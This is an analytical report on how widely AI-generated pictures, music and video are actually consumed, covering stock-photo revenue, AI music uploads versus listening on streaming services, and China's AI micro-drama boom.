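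Shutterstock (2026) reported that its first-quarter revenue from licensing pictures and other content fell 12 percent from a year earlier, mainly because it attracted too few new customers. The decline grew to 17 percent in the second quarter, for the same stated reason, and to 19 percent in the third, according to secwatch.observer's *Shutterstock Q3 revenue falls 33% to $173.9M* (2026). Third-quarter paid downloads fell from 111.7 million to 90.9 million, and subscribers from 1.06 million to 890,000. The company earned about $1.74 per download, almost exactly the same as a year before, so revenue fell because customers downloaded less.

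Its rival Getty Images has held up better. According to Getty Images' *Form 8-K* (2026), revenue from creative pictures, the kind AI can most easily replace, fell 2.6 percent in the second quarter. Editorial revenue, from news, sport and entertainment, rose 9.2 percent, probably helped by the soccer World Cup that began in June. Getty lost 10 percent of its customers over the year, but paid downloads fell only 2.8 percent, so those who left were mostly light users. Sales to large companies grew, while Getty's cheaper site, iStock, struggled. This fits the idea that big firms still pay for legal safety and small buyers often don't.

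AI may also be hurting these companies by making customers less likely to find them, even when it doesn't replace their pictures. StockStory's *The Top 5 Analyst Questions From Getty Images’s Q2 Earnings Call* (2026) reports that Getty's chief executive pointed to AI's effect on customers who arrive through search engines. Someone who gets an answer from a chatbot may never see a link to iStock. 中财网's Chinese-language report *GETY二季度业绩大失预期 AI搜索颠覆与并购成本双重打击* (2026) also mentions clients who make their own content, a trend that began before generative AI and that AI has sped up. Neither company says how much of its lost revenue comes from each cause.

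Getty's bankruptcy filing on October 21, 2026 is poor evidence that people have stopped buying pictures, because its total revenue had fallen only 2.5 percent in the second quarter. The company had about $1.46 billion of debt, high interest costs and a legal judgment of more than $100 million to pay, and its planned merger with Shutterstock had collapsed in July. The filing would cut more than $500 million of the debt while the business keeps running (Rijo, 2026, *Getty Images files Chapter 11 to cut more than $500m of debt*). A court will consider the plan on December 14.

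None of these accounts include the pictures that former customers now generate themselves, so people may be using more pictures than ever while the companies' revenue falls.

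## Why is AI music widely uploaded and little heard?

AI songs make up a third to a half of new uploads on the streaming services Apple Music and Deezer, but probably less than 1 percent of genuine listening. Much of that gap would exist even if people had made the songs, because hardly anyone plays a new track by an unknown act. Deezer and Spotify also keep many AI songs out of their recommendations, and some people upload them only to collect royalties from fake plays. Many listeners say they dislike AI music, but their dislike has probably had a limited effect so far because they often don't know they are hearing it.

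### The gap in numbers

Since January 2025, the French service Deezer has used software to detect tracks made entirely by AI. At first it found about 10,000 a day, according to Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026). The September figures below come from a Deezer press release (2025) and the November ones from a Deezer filing (2025). The January 2026 figures come from Music In Africa's *AI-generated music surges on Deezer as synthetic uploads spike sharply*, and the June ones from Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026). The last column is calculated from the other two.

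| Month | AI tracks a day | AI share of new tracks | Other new tracks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | 10% | 90,000 |
| September 2025 | 30,000 | 28% | 77,000 |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | 97,000 |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 94,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 95,000 |
| June 2026 | 90,000 | Over 50% on peak days | About 90,000 |

These figures are rounded, but they show no lasting fall in the number of other tracks. Musicians as a group don't seem to have cut back the way illustrators on Pixiv did, though some of the other tracks may contain AI vocals or instruments that Deezer doesn't count.

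Deezer's latest figures come from an October press release, *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). Deezer was still receiving nearly 90,000 AI tracks a day, and AI music accounted for 1 to 3 percent of streams. Up to 85 percent of the streams of AI tracks in 2025 were faked to earn royalties.

AI tracks account for 100 to 300 of every 10,000 streams on Deezer. If 85 percent of those are fake, 15 to 45 are genuine. Deezer found that 8 percent of all streams in 2025 were fraudulent, which leaves 9,200 genuine streams in total, so AI's share of genuine listening is about 0.2 to 0.5 percent. This estimate is rough because it combines a fraud rate from 2025 with a listening share from 2026, and Deezer's "up to 85 percent" is presumably the top of a range. Deezer also gives a figure of 70 percent for the fake share of AI streams, which would raise AI's share of genuine listening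 to between 0.3 and 1 percent.

Apple Music's numbers are similar. Oliver Schusser, who runs the service, said in an April interview that more than a third of the tracks it received were "100% AI" and that these tracks got less than 0.5 percent of listening, according to AppleInsider's *AI songs are flooding Apple Music*. Apple's open letter the next month gave a less precise figure, "significantly less than 1%" of plays, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple Music shares what it is doing to ‘keep music fair’*.

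Deezer sells its detection software to other companies, so it has a commercial reason to publicize how many AI songs are uploaded. But Apple built its own detector and found that AI songs made up a share of uploads not far below Deezer's figure, which makes both figures more believable.

### What counts as an AI song

Deezer estimates that its detection software misses about two AI tracks in every 1,000 and wrongly flags fewer than one human-made track in 10,000. At current volumes, it would miss about 180 AI tracks a day and wrongly flag no more than nine human-made ones, too few to matter. The error rate may be higher for songs from new generators or songs altered to avoid detection.

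Songs that AI only partly made are a much larger source of uncertainty. Deezer doesn't usually tag a track if a person used AI for some of it, such as the backing vocals or the melody. If a famous singer released a hit over an AI-made backing track, all of its streams would count as human-made music.

Musicians are making many songs partly with AI, but nobody knows how much people listen to them. Spotify lets artists disclose how they used AI on a track and receives tens of thousands of these disclosures a day. Apple's new "Made With AI" label will cover any song in which generative AI created a material part, according to *Apple Music's Big AI Test* (Barmack, 2026). If artists disclose their AI use honestly, the label's broad coverage alone should raise Apple's figure for AI listening.

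### How many plays would an unknown musician get?

Comparing uploads with streams makes any new music look unpopular, because a month's uploads are all new songs, while its streams include older music from the Beatles onward. Most people who upload new songs also have no fans.

Suppose a service receives 1,000 new tracks, half of them AI-made. Fifty are by musicians who already have an audience, and these get 95 percent of the plays of new music. The other 950, including all 500 AI tracks, share the remaining 5 percent equally, so the AI tracks get about 2.6 percent of the plays of new music. If a quarter of all listening is to new music, the AI tracks get about 0.7 percent of the total.

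Nobody in this example dislikes AI music, and the service treats every song alike. Yet AI music makes up 50 percent of new releases and less than 1 percent of listening, close to what Deezer and Apple report. The 95 percent figure comes from American music downloads in 2011, which were about that concentrated. The quarter is a guess, and doubling it would double AI's share of listening.

AI songs' share of genuine listening on Deezer is probably somewhat below 0.7 percent, so they may do worse than other unknown songs. AI books on Amazon get 61 percent fewer ratings than comparable human-written ones. If AI songs were at the same disadvantage to other unknown songs, their share in the example would drop to about 0.4 percent, which is within Deezer's range.

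Rareform Audio's *AI Music Slop* describes a study of Spotify from January to May 2026 in which 92.7 percent of AI tracks got fewer than 1,000 plays, the minimum for earning royalties there. It is hard to tell how much of this is because the tracks are AI-made without the same figure for human beginners, who also mostly go unheard. A proper test, which nobody seems to have published for music, would compare AI tracks with human-made ones from the same month and genre by artists with equally few followers.

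### Do listeners avoid it?

People's opinion of AI music is poor and getting worse. The research company Luminate asked people how they felt about AI in music and subtracted the share of negative answers from the share of positive ones. The difference fell from −13 to −20 percent between May and November 2025, according to Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms*, and the decline was especially notable among young listeners. About a third of people were indifferent.

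*Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) covers 9,000 people in eight countries. Among streaming users, 61 percent would try a fully AI-made song at least once out of curiosity, down from 66 percent a year earlier, and 41 percent would like to filter such songs out. Attitudes vary a lot by country. In Brazil, 61 percent think AI could be a valuable tool for making music, compared with 37 percent in the United States, where the figure fell by 17 points in a year.

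However, people can avoid AI music only if they know which songs are AI-made. In the same survey, 74 percent of streaming users thought they had no fully AI-made songs in their playlists. Deezer then checked the playlists of more than 53,000 people who joined from other services in October 2026 and found at least one such song in nearly 57 percent of them. Earlier in the year, the figure was 43 percent, according to The Decoder's *Free Deezer tool lets users on any streaming service check their playlists*.

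Having at least one AI-made song in a playlist doesn't mean that someone listens to AI music much. If 0.3 percent of the songs in people's playlists were AI-made, and they were spread evenly, someone with 280 songs would have a 57 percent chance of having at least one. People who switch to Deezer may also differ from those who stay with Spotify or Apple. But the finding suggests that many people keep AI songs without realizing it.

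The timing of the labels also makes dislike a less likely explanation. Apple reported its figure of less than 0.5 percent in April, four months before it announced a label visible to listeners, so most of its customers had no easy way to tell which songs to avoid. They could still have disliked how the songs sounded, but 97 percent of people in Deezer's 2025 survey couldn't pick out the AI music in a blind test.

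Spotify's evidence looks stronger but is partly circular. Paul (2026), in *Spotify Removes 75 Million Songs Identified as ‘AI-Generated Slop or Spam’*, quotes the company as finding a "clear pattern" that the tracks people skipped, ignored or complained about were consistently slop or spam. But Spotify relies partly on listeners' engagement and feedback to decide what counts as slop, so a song that people loved would be less likely to get that label. The category also includes duplicates and very short tracks, which listeners would skip whether or not AI had made them.

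### What the services recommend

Deezer attributes the low listening to its policy of excluding every track it detects as AI-made from its automatic recommendations and staff playlists. Listeners can still search for a song or follow a link to it, but they are unlikely to come across it by accident. Low listening on Deezer is therefore not a reliable measure of taste, and Deezer cannot tell from its figures how popular the songs would be if it recommended them.

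Spotify's rules are narrower. According to Tubefilter (2026), people may upload AI tracks and earn money from them, but Spotify doesn't recommend tracks it considers slop, and it removes the worst ones from the service. Since mid-September 2026, it has also put an "AI Persona" badge on acts that appear to show a realistic person who doesn't exist. It doesn't recommend these acts unless, for example, the listener follows them.

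The badge describes who the artist claims to be, not how the music was made. A real person who releases fully AI-made songs under their own name and photograph doesn't get one. Spotify is also starting with acts above a certain audience size, so the badge will miss many small accounts.

A rough comparison with Apple Music suggests that a ban on recommending AI songs, like Deezer's, isn't necessary to keep listening low. The measures in Apple's open letter, as 9to5Mac and Music In Africa's *Apple Music outlines AI measures in industry letter* describe them, don't include a general ban, yet both services report that AI songs get about half a percent or less of genuine listening. If the ban were the main reason for Deezer's low figure, Apple Music's should be much higher. However, Apple may push AI songs down its rankings without saying so, and any system that recommends what is already popular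 will pass over most newcomers.

For the few AI songs with a chance of success, recommendations probably matter much more. In the summer of 2025, songs by an AI band called The Velvet Sundown appeared in Discover Weekly, Spotify's personalized playlist, and in user-made playlists with hundreds of thousands of followers. The band got millions of streams in a few weeks, according to Michigan Public's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026). Spotify's new rules would make this harder to repeat.

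### Uploads that nobody plays

Fraud helps explain why people upload so many AI songs, but it can't explain why so few people listen to them. Fake plays inflate AI music's share of streams, which on Deezer would otherwise be even smaller than 1 to 3 percent.

A fraudster who uses software to play one song a million times is easy to catch. Spreading the plays over thousands of songs lowers that risk, and AI makes those songs almost free to produce. Spotify's *Fighting Impersonation, Spam, and Deception* lists mass uploads among the tricks that AI tools have made easier.

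Deezer goes further and says that fraud is "the primary purpose" of uploading AI tracks, but its figures don't establish that. They show that most streams of AI tracks are fake, and a few people with a small share of the songs could be responsible for those streams. Deezer also says that most AI tracks are never streamed. A fraudster earns nothing from a song that no bot plays, so many of these tracks probably have another explanation. Some may be hobbyists' songs, and others may come from people who upload hundreds of cheaply made songs in the hope that one catches on.

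Most fraudulent streams on Deezer are of songs that it hasn't identified as fully AI-made. Of every 10,000 streams, 800 are fraudulent, and AI tracks account for 85 to 255 of those, or between a tenth and a third.

In July 2026, Deezer announced that it would delete AI tracks used for fraud and any that nobody had streamed for six months. This will reduce AI's share of the songs available on Deezer, but the daily upload count will still include every new AI track.

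### AI acts with real audiences

A few AI acts have found large audiences. The poet Telisha Jones, from Mississippi, uses Suno to turn her words into R&B songs, which an AI-made singer called Xania Monet appears to perform. Monet reached the Billboard charts and signed a multimillion-dollar record deal in the fall of 2025. Another openly AI project, Breaking Rust, also charted. In 2026, the AI song "Celebrate Me" by IngaRose reached number one on iTunes in the United States, Britain, France, Canada and New Zealand, according to Quinn, in *Is AI Taking Over Our Music Platforms?*

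The iTunes result shows that some people will pay for an AI song when they could stream others at no extra cost. But few people still buy downloads, so a song can top that chart without many sales. In the Spotify study that Rareform Audio describes, 1,632 AI tracks earned more than $1,000 in royalties, or about one in 370.

The Velvet Sundown looked like an ordinary four-man psychedelic rock band until it was exposed as an AI project. The exposure led to an argument about labelling AI music, and Spotify later added badges for verified human artists and for AI personas. The band's play counts after the news broke don't measure how many fans it lost, because the publicity also attracted curious listeners. Monet is a more informative case because Jones was open about using AI and the act still charted and got a record deal, so disclosure doesn't always put listeners off. Some of Monet's appeal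 may come from having lyrics written by a person.

AI acts could find it harder to stay on the charts. Billboard now uses Deezer's software to help identify AI songs, and 60 percent of the streaming users surveyed for Wendel's report think fully AI-made tracks should not appear on the main charts alongside human-made ones.

### Listening outside the streaming services

When someone makes a birthday song on Suno and plays it at a party, Deezer and Apple have no record of it. Private songs like this don't need to find an audience, because each one starts with at least one interested listener.

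One More Shot AI's *AI Music Now Half of All Streaming Uploads* reports that 63 million people use AI music tools each month and that the tools brought in $333 million in 2025. This is a vendor's blog, and its total includes software that separates a recording into vocals and instruments, which many human musicians use. Revenue was about $5 per user for the year, so most users probably pay nothing.

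People seem to spend far more on making AI songs than the songs earn from listeners. According to Rareform Audio, AI music gets 0.3 percent of Spotify's monthly royalties. Spotify paid out $10 billion in 2024, so at that rate AI songs earn about $30 million a year there. Spotify has a little over 30 percent of the streaming market, so if AI songs do equally well on other services, they earn no more than about $100 million in total. The companies that make AI music tools took in more than three times that amount.

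People may also spend more time listening to AI music they made themselves than Spotify users spend listening to AI music there, although nobody publishes the hours. If Spotify's 777 million monthly users each listen for an hour a day and 0.3 percent of that time goes to AI music, the 63 million people who use AI music tools would match that total by each listening to their own songs for about 67 minutes a month. Someone who tries ten versions of a song before choosing one could easily reach that.

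The figures also leave out background music. Companies often license tracks for advertisements and shops from music libraries, and may not care who the artist is. CISAC, an international body of rights organizations for songwriters and other creators, has forecast that AI music will take around 60 percent of music libraries' revenue by 2028, Quinn reports.

The same forecast puts AI's share of streaming revenue at around 20 percent by 2028. If AI earned 0.3 percent of Spotify's royalties in early 2026, that share would have to grow more than sixtyfold to reach that level, so the forecast for streaming looks much too high. The forecast for music libraries is more plausible, because many buyers with similar needs have already chosen AI pictures.

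## Has AI video reached a mass audience?

AI video has reached a mass audience in China, where at least 600 million people watch AI-made micro-dramas, which are serials with very short episodes for phones. On the country's biggest micro-drama app, AI dramas seem to have overtaken dramas with real actors, although most AI dramas lose money. No AI video app in the West has reached an audience of that size, and OpenAI closed its app, Sora, after seven months.

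A micro-drama usually has dozens or hundreds of episodes of one to three minutes each. The stories are often about revenge, romance or time travel, and episodes tend to end on a cliffhanger. In the AI versions, software generates the actors, voices and sets. Some look like cartoons, but in June 2026 more than 70 percent of the new AI titles on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, had lifelike human characters, according to *AI短剧半年规模超220亿 产业爆发重塑内容生产逻辑* (杨, 2026).

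### A tenth of the cost

In early 2026, a high-quality AI drama cost about a tenth as much as a comparable one with real actors, and a team could finish 100 episodes in three days (Xinhua, *China's AI short-drama boom*, 2026). Costs vary widely among AI dramas. One person with no film training made the science-fiction serial *Guixu* for about 200,000 yuan ($30,000), and spent about 2,000 yuan on computing for each minute of video.

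The romance *Love Begins Under the Eaves* (情起屋檐下) cost far less, at about 20,000 yuan for a two-hour season, or 170 yuan a minute, including wages. Its producer gave the accounts to 央视网, the state broadcaster's website, for *AI短剧狂飙* (2026). The script came from a free web novel, and four or five people made each season in a week. Generating the pictures cost about 1 yuan per second, but some shots took three attempts, so computing cost 7,200 to 21,600 yuan a season.

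### How many new dramas are AI-made?

China's broadcasting regulator says that producers released about 550,000 micro-dramas in the first ten months of 2026, 17 times as many as in all of 2025, and that AI made more than 94 percent of them. *The rise of AI-generated micro-dramas* (闫, 2026) reports quarterly figures from an industry body, the China Netcasting Services Association, that are hard to reconcile with the regulator's.

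| Period | Who counted | All titles | AI | Live action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | Association | 128,000 | 122,000 | 6,000 |
| April to June | Association | 239,000 | 153,000 | 86,000 |
| January to October | Regulator | 550,000 | Over 517,000 | Under 33,000 |

The association counted 92,000 live-action dramas released by the end of June, but the regulator's figures imply at most 33,000 by the end of October. At least one of these figures must be wrong if both use the same definition.

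The regulator's version fits the other evidence better. Its multiples imply that producers released only about 33,000 micro-dramas of any kind in 2025, so releasing 86,000 live-action ones in three months would have required an extraordinary boom and a huge workforce. 张, 蒋 and colleagues (2026) at Peking University estimated in *2025年中国微短剧产业格局与就业发展报告* that micro-dramas took about 37 million days of work in 2025, or roughly 1,100 per title. At that rate, 86,000 titles would have taken about 96 million days.

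The monthly totals also suggest that the association counted titles the regulator left out. Yicai Global's *China’s Micro-Drama Output Soars Past 2025 Total as AI Production Booms* (2026) reports that the regulator counted 430,000 titles by the end of August. Subtracting the association's first-half total leaves 63,000 for July and August, or about 32,000 a month, although releases ran at about 60,000 a month in September and October. Removing the 86,000 from the association's total raises the July and August figure to about 75,000 a month, much closer to the surrounding months. This is a guess, but the association may have included older live-action dramas that producers uploaded again, or very small amateur productions.

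This matters for the live-action recovery that the association announced in July. According to 中国新闻网's *微短剧二季度成绩单* (2026), live-action releases doubled between April and May, and their share of all releases rose from a tenth in the first quarter to nearly 40 percent in the second. But in the association's count for the first quarter, the live-action share was below 5 percent, so its definition of live action may have changed. Producers also registered 461 "key" micro-dramas in the second quarter, 26 percent more than in the first, which suggests growing interest in bigger projects but doesn't show how many will use real actors. Live action probably did recover somewhat from a very low level, but by much less than the jump to 40 percent suggests.

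### Do people watch them?

Chinese media have reported that AI dramas account for less than 4 percent of plays, and also that they account for more than half of viewing time. The two figures seem to contradict each other.

The low figure appears in 新浪网's *AI短剧产量占比超95%播放量却不到4%，为什么观众还是更爱真人剧？* (2026), which applies it to the whole first quarter. The article reports that AI dramas outnumbered live-action ones by 50 to 1, yet live action got 25 times as many plays. But its own counts for the quarter, 122,000 AI dramas and 6,000 live-action ones, give a ratio of only about 20 to 1, so the other two ratios probably describe a different period. 新浪网's *真人短剧靠什么留住观众？* (2026) gives the same two ratios only for the Spring Festival season, the holiday period around the Lunar New Year, and credits them to a report by the web portal Sohu. Neither article says who counted the plays. The first states that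 its data come largely from bloggers and industry watchers, and the second carries a notice that AI wrote it.

The high figure comes from a report by the technology outlet 36Kr, relayed in 凤凰网科技's *5个人里4个在看AI内容，红果员工：通吃男女老少，就是一款国民App* (2026). It covers Hongguo, a free micro-drama app from ByteDance, the company behind Douyin and TikTok. According to the report, of every five Hongguo users, two watch dramas with lifelike AI actors, two watch 3D animation and one watches live action. By some point in the first half of 2026, users were spending more time on AI dramas than on live action. The report quotes a Hongguo employee but gives no source for the viewing data.

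| | "Under 4 percent" | "More than live action" |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Spring Festival 2026, later repeated for the whole quarter | By some point in the first half of 2026 |
| Where | All platforms, supposedly | Hongguo |
| Measure | Plays | Viewing time |
| Traced to | A Sohu report | A 36Kr report |

Both could be true, because the audience for AI dramas grew quickly after the holiday. 杨 reports that the analytics firm DataEye counted 515.7 billion plays of AI dramas on Douyin in the first half of the year. June had 155.8 billion, more than twice the monthly average from January to May. The typical animated AI drama gained 789,000 plays in January and 4.1 million in June.

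The 4 percent figure can't apply to the middle of the year. If June's AI plays on Douyin had been 4 percent of all micro-drama plays, the total would have been about 3.9 trillion, or around 150 episodes a day for each of China's roughly 850 million micro-drama users.

Hongguo's charts support the higher figure. On September 7, its list of the ten most-played dramas had no live-action title, according to 投中网's *没看过姜月初，朋友说我“有点土* (2026). Two days earlier, the twelfth season of an AI fantasy serial had set the app's popularity record. AI dramas very likely account for most viewing on Hongguo now, though a top ten shows only one day's biggest hits and nobody has published an audited split of viewing time. Their share across all platforms is unknown, partly because some platforms count a play at the first click and others only after the viewer has stayed for a while.

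AI therefore accounts for a far larger share of consumption here than in new books (about 12 percent) or music (less than 1 percent). Individual AI titles may still do badly. If AI dramas make up 94 percent of those on offer and get half the viewing, the average live-action drama is watched about 16 times as much as the average AI one.

### Where the viewing time came from

Hongguo had 168 million daily users in July 2026, twice as many as a year earlier and more than China's four main apps for full-length television and film combined. The average user spent 125 minutes a day on it, up from 92 a year before, according to *1.68亿人追短剧 红果开始收割用户时间* (炽野, 2026). *红果月均使用时长超8300亿分钟，短剧创作者赚钱更难了* (邹 and 谭, 2026) reports that users spent a total of about 832 billion minutes a month on the app in July and August, based on data from QuestMobile, which tracks app use. All these figures include live-action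 dramas.

Some of that time came from longer shows. Over the past year, monthly viewing time on the four long-video apps fell by between 24 and 47 percent, according to 巨潮WAVE's *红果短剧掀了所有人的桌子* (2026). The three largest now get about 220 billion minutes a month together, so they must have lost roughly 70 to 195 billion. Hongguo's increases in users and in minutes per user imply a gain of about 535 billion. Even if all the time those three apps lost had gone to Hongguo, it would explain little more than a third of Hongguo's growth. The rest came from other micro-drama services, short videos and games, or from time when people weren't looking at a screen.

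People don't give all of those minutes their full attention. ChinaTechNews' *AI micro dramas turn China's entertainment industry on its head* (2026) describes an out-of-work actress named Oksana who falls asleep at night to the sound of AI dramas.

AI doesn't explain all of Hongguo's growth either. By the last quarter of 2025, before AI dramas came to dominate production, its average user was already spending more time on it each day than Douyin's average user spent on Douyin. A ByteDance engineer told 邹 and 谭 that free viewing, plots from the company's web-novel app, good recommendations and heavy promotion were already driving the app's growth before the company released its video generator, Seedance. AI added an enormous supply of new episodes for people who were already watching.

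### How much money there is

AI dramas took in more than 22 billion yuan ($3.3 billion) in the first five months of 2026, and DataEye expects about 40 billion for the year. That would be about a third of the whole micro-drama market, which should exceed 120 billion yuan according to *AI-made micro-dramas boom in China as industry turns to quality* (Zhang, 2026).

That forecast looks cautious. At the pace of the first five months, AI dramas would take in 53 billion yuan over the year, or 44 percent of the market. The market's size is also uncertain. The Peking University team expected it to reach 200 billion yuan in 2026, which would put AI's share between 20 and 26 percent. All of these revenue shares are well below AI's share of releases, as was also true for books.

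DataEye put the 2025 market for animated AI dramas at 16.8 billion yuan, according to 钛媒体's *2026年AI短剧* (2026). If the estimates are comparable, AI revenue is growing by about 23 billion yuan this year and the whole market by about 20 billion. Live action would then be earning only slightly less than last year, despite the rapid growth of AI's audience.

Hongguo is free and advertisers pay for most of what people watch there, so these sums don't measure what viewers spend. Spread over 600 million viewers, 22 billion yuan in five months is about 7 yuan, or a little over a dollar, per person per month.

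### Most dramas lose money

DataEye treats 50 million views as the point where a drama breaks even, and only 1.3 percent of AI dramas reach it. The firm found 221,900 new AI dramas on Douyin in the first half of 2026. Of these, 1,055, or one in 210, passed 100 million plays, and together they must have accounted for at least a fifth of all AI drama plays.

The 50-million-play threshold is only a rough guide to who makes money. Producers used to earn 30 to 100 yuan per 10,000 plays and now earn 5 to 10, according to 投中网. At the new rates, 50 million plays bring in 25,000 to 50,000 yuan. That covers a season made for 20,000 yuan, but a more polished drama costing 100,000 yuan would need 100 to 200 million plays. The historical drama *砚边青梅* passed 100 million plays, and fans went to a museum in Xi'an to look for its hero's name on a stone tablet. Its four makers, who all have other jobs, told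 央视网 that the income had yet to catch up.

*Love Begins Under the Eaves* has been played 370 million times on Douyin. Its eight seasons cost about 160,000 yuan and have earned more than a million. But the company that made it has also made at least 50 dramas that lost money. If each cost as much as one season of the hit and earned nothing, the losses would have used up the hit's whole profit. The company's chairman calls the business a gamble. In March, nearly 40 firms were making dramas for foreign markets alongside his, and two or three are left.

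AI has made production cheap for everyone, so producers now compete by buying promotion. 投中网 reports that paid promotion accounts for about 70 percent of a drama's total cost. Studios that make AI dramas to order can now charge several hundred yuan a minute, down from several thousand at the start of the year.

It is hard to say how much of this failure is due to AI, because nobody has published a comparable success rate for live action. Zhang cites a report by a Beijing trade association that attributes a falling share of hits to AI. But the share would fall even if AI dramas were as good as the others, because viewers have limited time and producers released 17 times as many titles.

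### Actors without work

The actor 许鹏 appeared in nearly ten micro-dramas between July 2025 and the Spring Festival. The company he worked with promised him two more after the holiday, but in March he learned that it had laid off staff, cut more than half of its live-action projects and turned several scripts over to AI. Xinmin Weekly (2026) reported that he was selling vegetables at country markets in his hometown in Shandong. Another actor, Oksana, used to have more offers than she could take. She now struggles to find a part because many of the companies she worked for have stopped filming, and another former actor delivers packages.

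There are no figures for how many people have lost work. The Peking University team estimated that micro-dramas directly employed about 690,000 people in 2025, including crews as well as actors, so the number at risk is large. These accounts also cast some doubt on the association's figures, because Oksana and her friends were still short of work in November, five months after the quarter in which live-action releases supposedly rose fourteenfold.

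Oksana lost her job to AI but still watches AI dramas. She told her interviewer that they are "truly good", although she finds them formulaic and tiring after a while.

### An AI film in cinemas

In April 2026, the head of the streaming company iQIYI predicted that an AI-made feature might become a hit by autumn (杨 (2026), in *爱奇艺CEO龚宇：AI长片今秋或现爆款*). On October 23, the film studio Bona released *Sanxingdui: Future Past*, which it promoted as the first AI feature in Chinese cinemas. By November 11, the film had grossed only 1.8 million yuan, or about $270,000. At 40 yuan a ticket, that would be about 45,000 people.

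One flop is weak evidence about AI films in general. The iQIYI chief said in the same interview that conventional films costing tens of millions of yuan quite often take in only a few million, and Bona already has another AI feature in production. But the film shows that the huge audience for AI video on phones won't necessarily watch it in a cinema. Cinemagoers have to choose one film, pay for it and give up an evening, whereas Hongguo users can leave a drama they dislike after a minute.

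According to Xinhua, technical faults such as changing faces, shifting backgrounds and gaps in the plot still spoil longer AI films. Viewers may forgive these faults more easily in a two-minute episode than in a two-hour film on a big screen.

### Sora, Vibes and YouTube

In September 2025, OpenAI launched the Sora app, which had a scrolling feed like TikTok's, except that every clip was AI-made. Users could put themselves and their friends in the clips. A million people downloaded the app within five days, but OpenAI shut the consumer app down seven months after launch (Rowand and Vickery, 2026, *Is Video AI Having Its GPT-3 Moment?*).

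Sora's early downloads show that people were curious, and its closure doesn't prove that they all lost interest. Its economics were also much worse than a micro-drama's. At Google's current prices, a ten-second clip costs between 50 cents and $4 to generate. If a clip costs $1 and 20 friends watch it, each view costs five cents, compared with less than a hundredth of a cent per play for *Love Begins Under the Eaves*. A company that runs a free app for making videos has to pay for all the ones that almost nobody sees, whereas in China the studios take that loss.

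Meta opened a similar feed, Vibes, inside its Meta AI app in the same month as Sora. The audience for Vibes is harder to judge from the app's popularity, because many people open Meta AI for the chatbot.

In late 2025, the video-editing company Kapwing opened a new YouTube account and classed 104 of the first 500 Shorts (brief vertical videos) it was shown, or 21 percent, as AI-made. The figure reflects what YouTube recommends to a new account, not the share of viewing that goes to AI videos. Regular users may see a different proportion, because their recommendations are based on what they have watched before.

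Kapwing also checked 15,000 of the world's most popular channels and found 278 that published only AI videos, with about 63 billion views in total. YouTube was reporting around 200 billion views of Shorts every day in 2025, so the channels' lifetime total equaled the views Shorts received in about eight hours. AI videos on other channels would add to the total, which has surely grown since. DataEye counted well over twice as many plays of AI dramas on Douyin in June 2026 alone as the 278 channels' total. Neither view counts nor a test account can measure AI's share of the time people spend on YouTube.

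Chinese-style micro-dramas have also spread abroad, and AI versions are following. In one week of May 2026, AI titles made up more than 80 percent of the worldwide top 20 in SocialPeta's *Short Drama Weekly Ranking* (2026). But SocialPeta tracks advertising, so the ranking is better evidence of what publishers promote than of what people watch.

### Why China?

Free viewing helped micro-dramas become popular, but it can't be the main difference, because YouTube is free too, and so was Sora. Free dramas with advertisements grew from 11 to 50 percent of the Chinese market between January and October 2024, according to 王's *红果的闭环*. Before that, viewers often had to pay at the most exciting point in the story. The American company Quibi tried to sell short professional dramas by subscription in 2020. It had nearly $2 billion and famous actors, but it had effectively failed within six months.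 Forrester's *Microdramas* attributes this to the subscription and to viewers not yet being used to finding entertainment in a feed. Quibi's dramas had human casts, so people's feelings about AI didn't cause its failure.

The stories probably matter more than the price. Micro-dramas give people a reason to come back, whereas a Sora clip lasted only seconds and had no next episode. Small teams can also easily copy their familiar plots. Most lifelike AI dramas reuse the subjects of successful live-action ones, according to the association's July guide. AI also has an advantage in fantasy, where monsters and battles are expensive to film. According to QuestMobile, fantasy attracts 81.7 percent of the AI drama audience, compared with 34.8 percent of the audience for all micro-dramas.

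The effect of ByteDance's support is harder to judge. The company supplies the novels, the video generator, the Hongguo app and much of the promotion, so viewers have never had to search for AI dramas. Hongguo's figures don't show how many AI dramas viewers would watch if the app recommended live action just as often.

The best-supported explanation is that AI micro-dramas fit an existing habit. Micro-dramas already had 718 million monthly users in February 2026, according to QuestMobile's *2026短剧行业洞察报告* (2026), so AI producers could make more of what people already watched, while Sora and Vibes required people to take up something new. Even in China, apps devoted to animated AI dramas are still fairly small. In May, Hongguo's separate app for them had 39 million monthly users and its rival 火龙漫剧 had 10 million, compared with 356 million for the main Hongguo app, which carries both AI and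 live-action dramas (杨 (2026), in *QuestMobile 2026年短剧营销行业报告*).

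## Does it matter to consumers that a person made it?

Whether a person made something matters less to consumers than most people say it does, though it matters more for a favorite singer than for a stock photo. When people aren't told who made a story, song or picture, they can tell AI work from human work little better than by guessing, and they often prefer the AI version. Once they know that AI made it, they usually rate the same work somewhat lower. Whether they also pay less is less clear, because the two best payment experiments had conflicting results. The human-made premium is the extra money people will pay, or the extra attention they give, because a person made the thing.

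### Can people tell?

In the fall of 2024, the blog Astral Codex Ten posted 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-made, and asked readers which ones a person had made. More than 11,000 people took the test. The median score was 60 percent, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. The participants volunteered for a test about AI art, so they may be better than most people at telling the two apart. But the AI pictures came from people who make AI art, and were probably better than most AI pictures online.

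In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) used the answers to study how taste affects these guesses. People called their own favorite picture human-made 76.6 percent of the time, while everyone else called the same pictures human-made 54.6 percent of the time. The gap was similar whether AI or a person had made the favorite. Among the people most hostile to AI art, 47 percent had an AI-made favorite, not far below the 52 percent that random choice would produce, so someone can sincerely dislike AI art and still keep choosing it. Chen and colleagues can't tell whether people enjoy a picture more because they think a person made it, or assume a person made it because they enjoy it.

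Listeners do no better with music. In Deezer's 2025 blind test, 9,000 people heard two AI songs and one human-made song, and 97 percent failed, according to Wendel. If passing meant getting all three right, coin flips would have failed about 88 percent of the time, so listeners did worse than chance, probably because they assumed that most songs were human-made. Someone who heard no difference and called one song in five AI at random would fail 97 percent of the time. *Echoes of Humanity* (2025) describes a simpler test, in which listeners heard one AI song and one by an independent musician. When the researchers paired the songs at random, listeners did no better than guessing.

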